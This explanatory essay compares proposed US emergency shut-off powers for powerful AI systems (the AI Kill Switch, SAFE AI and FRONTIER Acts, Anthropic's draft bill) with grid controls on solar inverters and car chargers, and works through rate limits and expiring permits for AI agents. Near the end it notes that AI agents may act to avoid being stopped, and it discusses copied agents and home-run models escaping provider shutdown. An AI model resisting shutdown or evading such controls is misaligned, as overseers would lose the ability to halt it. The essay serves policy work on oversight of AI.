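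The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The homeland security secretary could order a company to slow or shut down a system that can cause catastrophic harm, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). A company without a switch could be fined up to $2 million a day, and one that disobeyed an order up to $20 million.

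Some solar systems in South Australia were required to have an off switch but didn't respond when it was used. An AI developer would have to test its own switch regularly, because requiring one doesn't ensure that it works.

By early December, Congress had three broader bills to consider. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, but the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline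 For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

The third bill, the FRONTIER Act, sets no binding federal safety standards. None of the three would override stronger state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, Senate negotiators had been working on a draft that would override those laws and let the government block unsafe models.

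The July version of the FRONTIER Act would give the commerce secretary emergency power to suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The bill defines this as a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident involving weapons, unsupervised crimes or loss of control. The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding, and it would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and expire after 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only on a fresh finding.

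Each order would have to state its reasons and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court. Federal officials could restrict a model on these grounds only through this procedure, so they could not use export controls instead.

Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico published in October, has nearly the same threshold. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) puts it at an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The main difference is that the FRONTIER Act lets the secretary stop the model and the developer challenge the order afterwards, while Anthropic's draft requires the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court first.

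*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) says the court would decide "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to revise part of the draft. The company called the wording on state laws "not precise enough".

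Anthropic has some reason to want a judge involved. In June, it withdrew two models from all users because of a government department's order, and grid emergencies show the danger of letting whoever uses a power decide when an emergency exists. But a two-week court hearing would be far too slow for software that acts in seconds. On the German grid, the operator acts within minutes and the regulator can check its log later. A sensible compromise would let the secretary halt a model at once but make the order lapse after a week unless a court confirmed it. The FRONTIER Act's 45 days is a long time to keep a product off the market on a preliminary finding.

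All these emergency powers, like South Australia's solar shut-off, are for catastrophes. They wouldn't apply to an AI agent that overloads a booking site, because it injures nobody. AI seems to have no equivalent yet of Germany's section 14a, which allows mild limits, with legal safeguards, during ordinary congestion.

### What the grid's rules would look like for AI agents

In Germany, a large new heat pump can be connected to the grid only if it is controllable. A bank or shop could similarly admit only AI agents that present an identifier, name a responsible person or company, and have passed a test showing that they can be stopped. Chan and colleagues describe most of the parts of such a scheme. The identifier would distinguish one running copy of an agent from another and could carry certificates, for instance about the tools that copy can use. A link to a legal identity would work like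 a car's number plate, and a trusted intermediary could keep the name private until someone had good reason to ask for it.

Services could also give AI agents a separate channel with its own rules. Companies can build these things largely from existing technology, though some certificates would include claims that nobody can verify. Getting AI agents to use the channel is harder, because they can also open web pages meant for people, and tests for telling agents from people are unreliable. Chan and colleagues suggest making the channel faster and more generous than the human one. South Australia similarly attracted most new solar customers to flexible export limits by making the fixed limit much lower.

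Services can easily base limits on measured overload. They already record how many requests arrive each second, how long they take and how many fail, so a service could announce in advance the level at which it would slow AI agents down. But the service itself would decide whether that level had been reached. A travel site that dislikes AI agents comparing its prices could falsely declare an overload whenever they appeared. An outside auditor would need access to the readings to detect this.

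The principle of the least necessary reduction would favour slowing an AI agent over blocking it, and stopping one copy over withdrawing the model from everyone. Slowing an agent is the mildest of these measures and also the easiest, because websites have limited the rate of requests for decades. Stopping one copy requires an identifier that works across services. Chan and colleagues compare such identifiers to the process numbers in an operating system, which let an administrator stop one program without switching off the computer.

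A guaranteed minimum level of access could let an AI agent finish a purchase it has begun, save its work and notify its user. The user should also be able to continue by hand, which a service with separate channels for AI agents and people can allow by closing only the agents' channel. But an AI agent that is attacking a system has to be cut off completely, because a single malicious request can expose thousands of passwords. A grid operator can safely leave a charger 4.2 kilowatts because the risk to the grid depends on the total load.

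For an AI agent, the equivalent of an operating envelope is a budget. A user might get 500 requests an hour and €200 a day, which the agent could use however the user liked. Banks and online services already enforce such limits outside the agent, so the limits hold even if it misunderstands its instructions. Budgets work only for things that people can count, so they can't limit dishonesty.

The SAFE AI Act would apply a similar idea to developers. According to Hashim and colleagues, CAISI, the federal government's AI standards centre, could make them set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow.

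An AI agent's fallback setting could be a permit that expires after ten minutes unless the company running the agent renews it. If the company withdrew permission or the connection failed, the agent would lose access to its tools after five minutes on average. This is probably the easiest of the new controls to build, because online services already commonly use short-lived access keys. For 100,000 agents, the server would handle about 167 renewals a second, a modest load.

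A permit that AI agents must renew through a server has the same weakness as solar inverters that stop when they go offline. Anyone who can disable the server can stop every agent that depends on it, including one that arranges a patient's hospital transport. Each agent would also need enough time to finish or cancel what it was doing before it stopped.

A public log could be modelled on Germany's monthly lists, with large services and model providers publishing how many AI agents they limited, for how long and based on what measurements. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, Congress would receive each emergency order and a report every six months, but these would cover only government actions. Companies can easily compile such records but are reluctant to publish embarrassing incidents. Chan and colleagues point to aviation, where confidential reporting reduces this reluctance. They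 also warn that AI agents could flood a reporting system with convincing false reports.

Setting an end date requires no technology. The FRONTIER Act's deadlines apply to each order, while Germany's deadline for preventive control ends the legal authority to use it. AI laws could use both kinds of deadline, because a threshold that makes sense in 2026 may be badly wrong two years later. Hashim criticizes Anthropic's draft because it never lets the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or safe models, so only a new act of Congress could tighten the rules. An expiry date would at least force Congress to return to the subject.

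### Thousands of AI agents at one booking service

Suppose tickets for a concert go on sale at 10 a.m. The booking service can handle 2,000 requests a second, and people using the site send 800. Another 6,000 customers have each sent an AI agent that checks for seats every two seconds. The total is

800 + 6,000 × 0.5 = 3,800 requests a second

Pages stop loading, although no AI agent has malfunctioned.

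The service can work out a limit in the same way as a German network operator does for car chargers. If it leaves human visitors alone, each AI agent can send

(2,000 − 800) / 6,000 = 0.2 requests a second

or one every five seconds. Necessity doesn't justify a stricter limit. If a tenth of the AI agents ignore it and continue at full speed, they use 300 requests a second. The other 5,400 then have to share 900, which is one every six seconds each. With identifiers, the service could block the 600 that ignored the limit and spare the rest.

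Blocking all the AI agents for a few minutes would cause a rebound when the block ended. If 6,000 agents returned in the same second, they would send three times as many requests as the service can handle. If each first waited a random time of up to ten minutes, only about ten would return each second. Programmers already use random waits to prevent such surges, as British car chargers do. A ten-minute wait rarely matters to a parked car, but it may decide who gets a concert ticket. The service would therefore do better to assign places in a queue at random than to serve whoever returns first.

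Copying makes the problem harder. Suppose 1,000 of the 6,000 customers each start ten copies of their AI agent. The service now receives requests from

5,000 + 1,000 × 10 = 15,000 AI agents

and an equal share falls to 0.08 requests a second. A customer with one AI agent gets a request every 12.5 seconds, while a customer with ten gets one every 1.25 seconds. The limit now rewards the people who made the overload worse.

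Dividing the capacity by customer instead gives each of the 6,000 customers 0.2 requests a second again. But the service then has to identify which AI agents belong to the same person. Customer accounts help until people open ten accounts each, so a reliable limit requires linking accounts to real identities, which reduces privacy. That may be reasonable for buying concert tickets, which often carry a name anyway, but much less so for looking up a medical condition.

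The service might also turn the AI agents away and so shift the overload to a ticket resale site. A shared identifier would let the resale site recognize the agents, but wouldn't give it more capacity.

### Where the comparison fails

A car charger is bolted to a wall, and adding a second one takes money and an electrician's visit, but a user can copy an AI agent in seconds or move it to a server in another country. An AI agent can also start other agents and divide a task among them. Chan and colleagues suggest that identifiers could link these agents to the original, but this works only if the agents carry them. Some AI models are free to download, and the provider cannot switch off a copy that someone runs at home. If an agent runs on such a copy, reports from the people and services it deals with may be the only way to learn what it is doing.

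AI agents also have no equivalent of the electricity meter, which lets a network operator check whether a home is keeping to a limit without knowing what is happening inside. No single company sees everything an AI agent does. The model provider sees the model's inputs and outputs but often not their consequences. A website's operator sees the agent's requests but not which model produced them, and can't reliably identify the agent by its internet address, because addresses can change and several users may share one.

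Model providers are the nearest thing AI agents have to a grid connection point, because a few companies supply the strongest models. They can stop every agent that relies on their servers, much as an inverter manufacturer can reach the inverters it has sold. This power is useful in an emergency, but it raises the same objection as manufacturers' access, because providers usually act under terms they wrote themselves.

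Harm from software agents is often harder to measure than an overload. Engineers can calculate the current at which a cable overheats, and they can add up requests to a server in a similar way. But a thousand AI agents writing product reviews might be helping real customers or deceiving them, and no one can tell which by counting the reviews. When the decision to stop or limit an agent depends on judgement instead of measurement, its owner needs an independent reviewer even more than the owner of a device on the grid does.

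Stopping a car charger ends the strain it puts on the cable, but stopping an AI agent won't bring back money or private data it has already sent. Chan and colleagues therefore propose ways to reverse an agent's actions, as banks do with fraudulent payments. They acknowledge that some harm can't be undone, and that easy reversals might make developers and users less careful. Insurance that leaves users with part of the loss could reduce the second problem.

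AI agents may also act to avoid being stopped, as no heat pump does, so a stop shouldn't depend on their cooperation.

Data centres that run AI models have electricity meters, and a 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, makes it possible to cut power to large ones during a shortage. It covers customers of 75 megawatts or more. Those that connect after 2025 must generally have equipment that lets grid operators cut their power before or while households lose theirs. Cutting off one 75-megawatt data centre saves as much power as limiting about 11,000 German car chargers from 11 kilowatts to 4.2. But the trigger is an electricity shortage, whatever the computers are doing. Cutting the power would be an extremely crude way to stop a misbehaving AI agent, because everything else in the building could stop too, while the agent might carry on from a data centre in another state.
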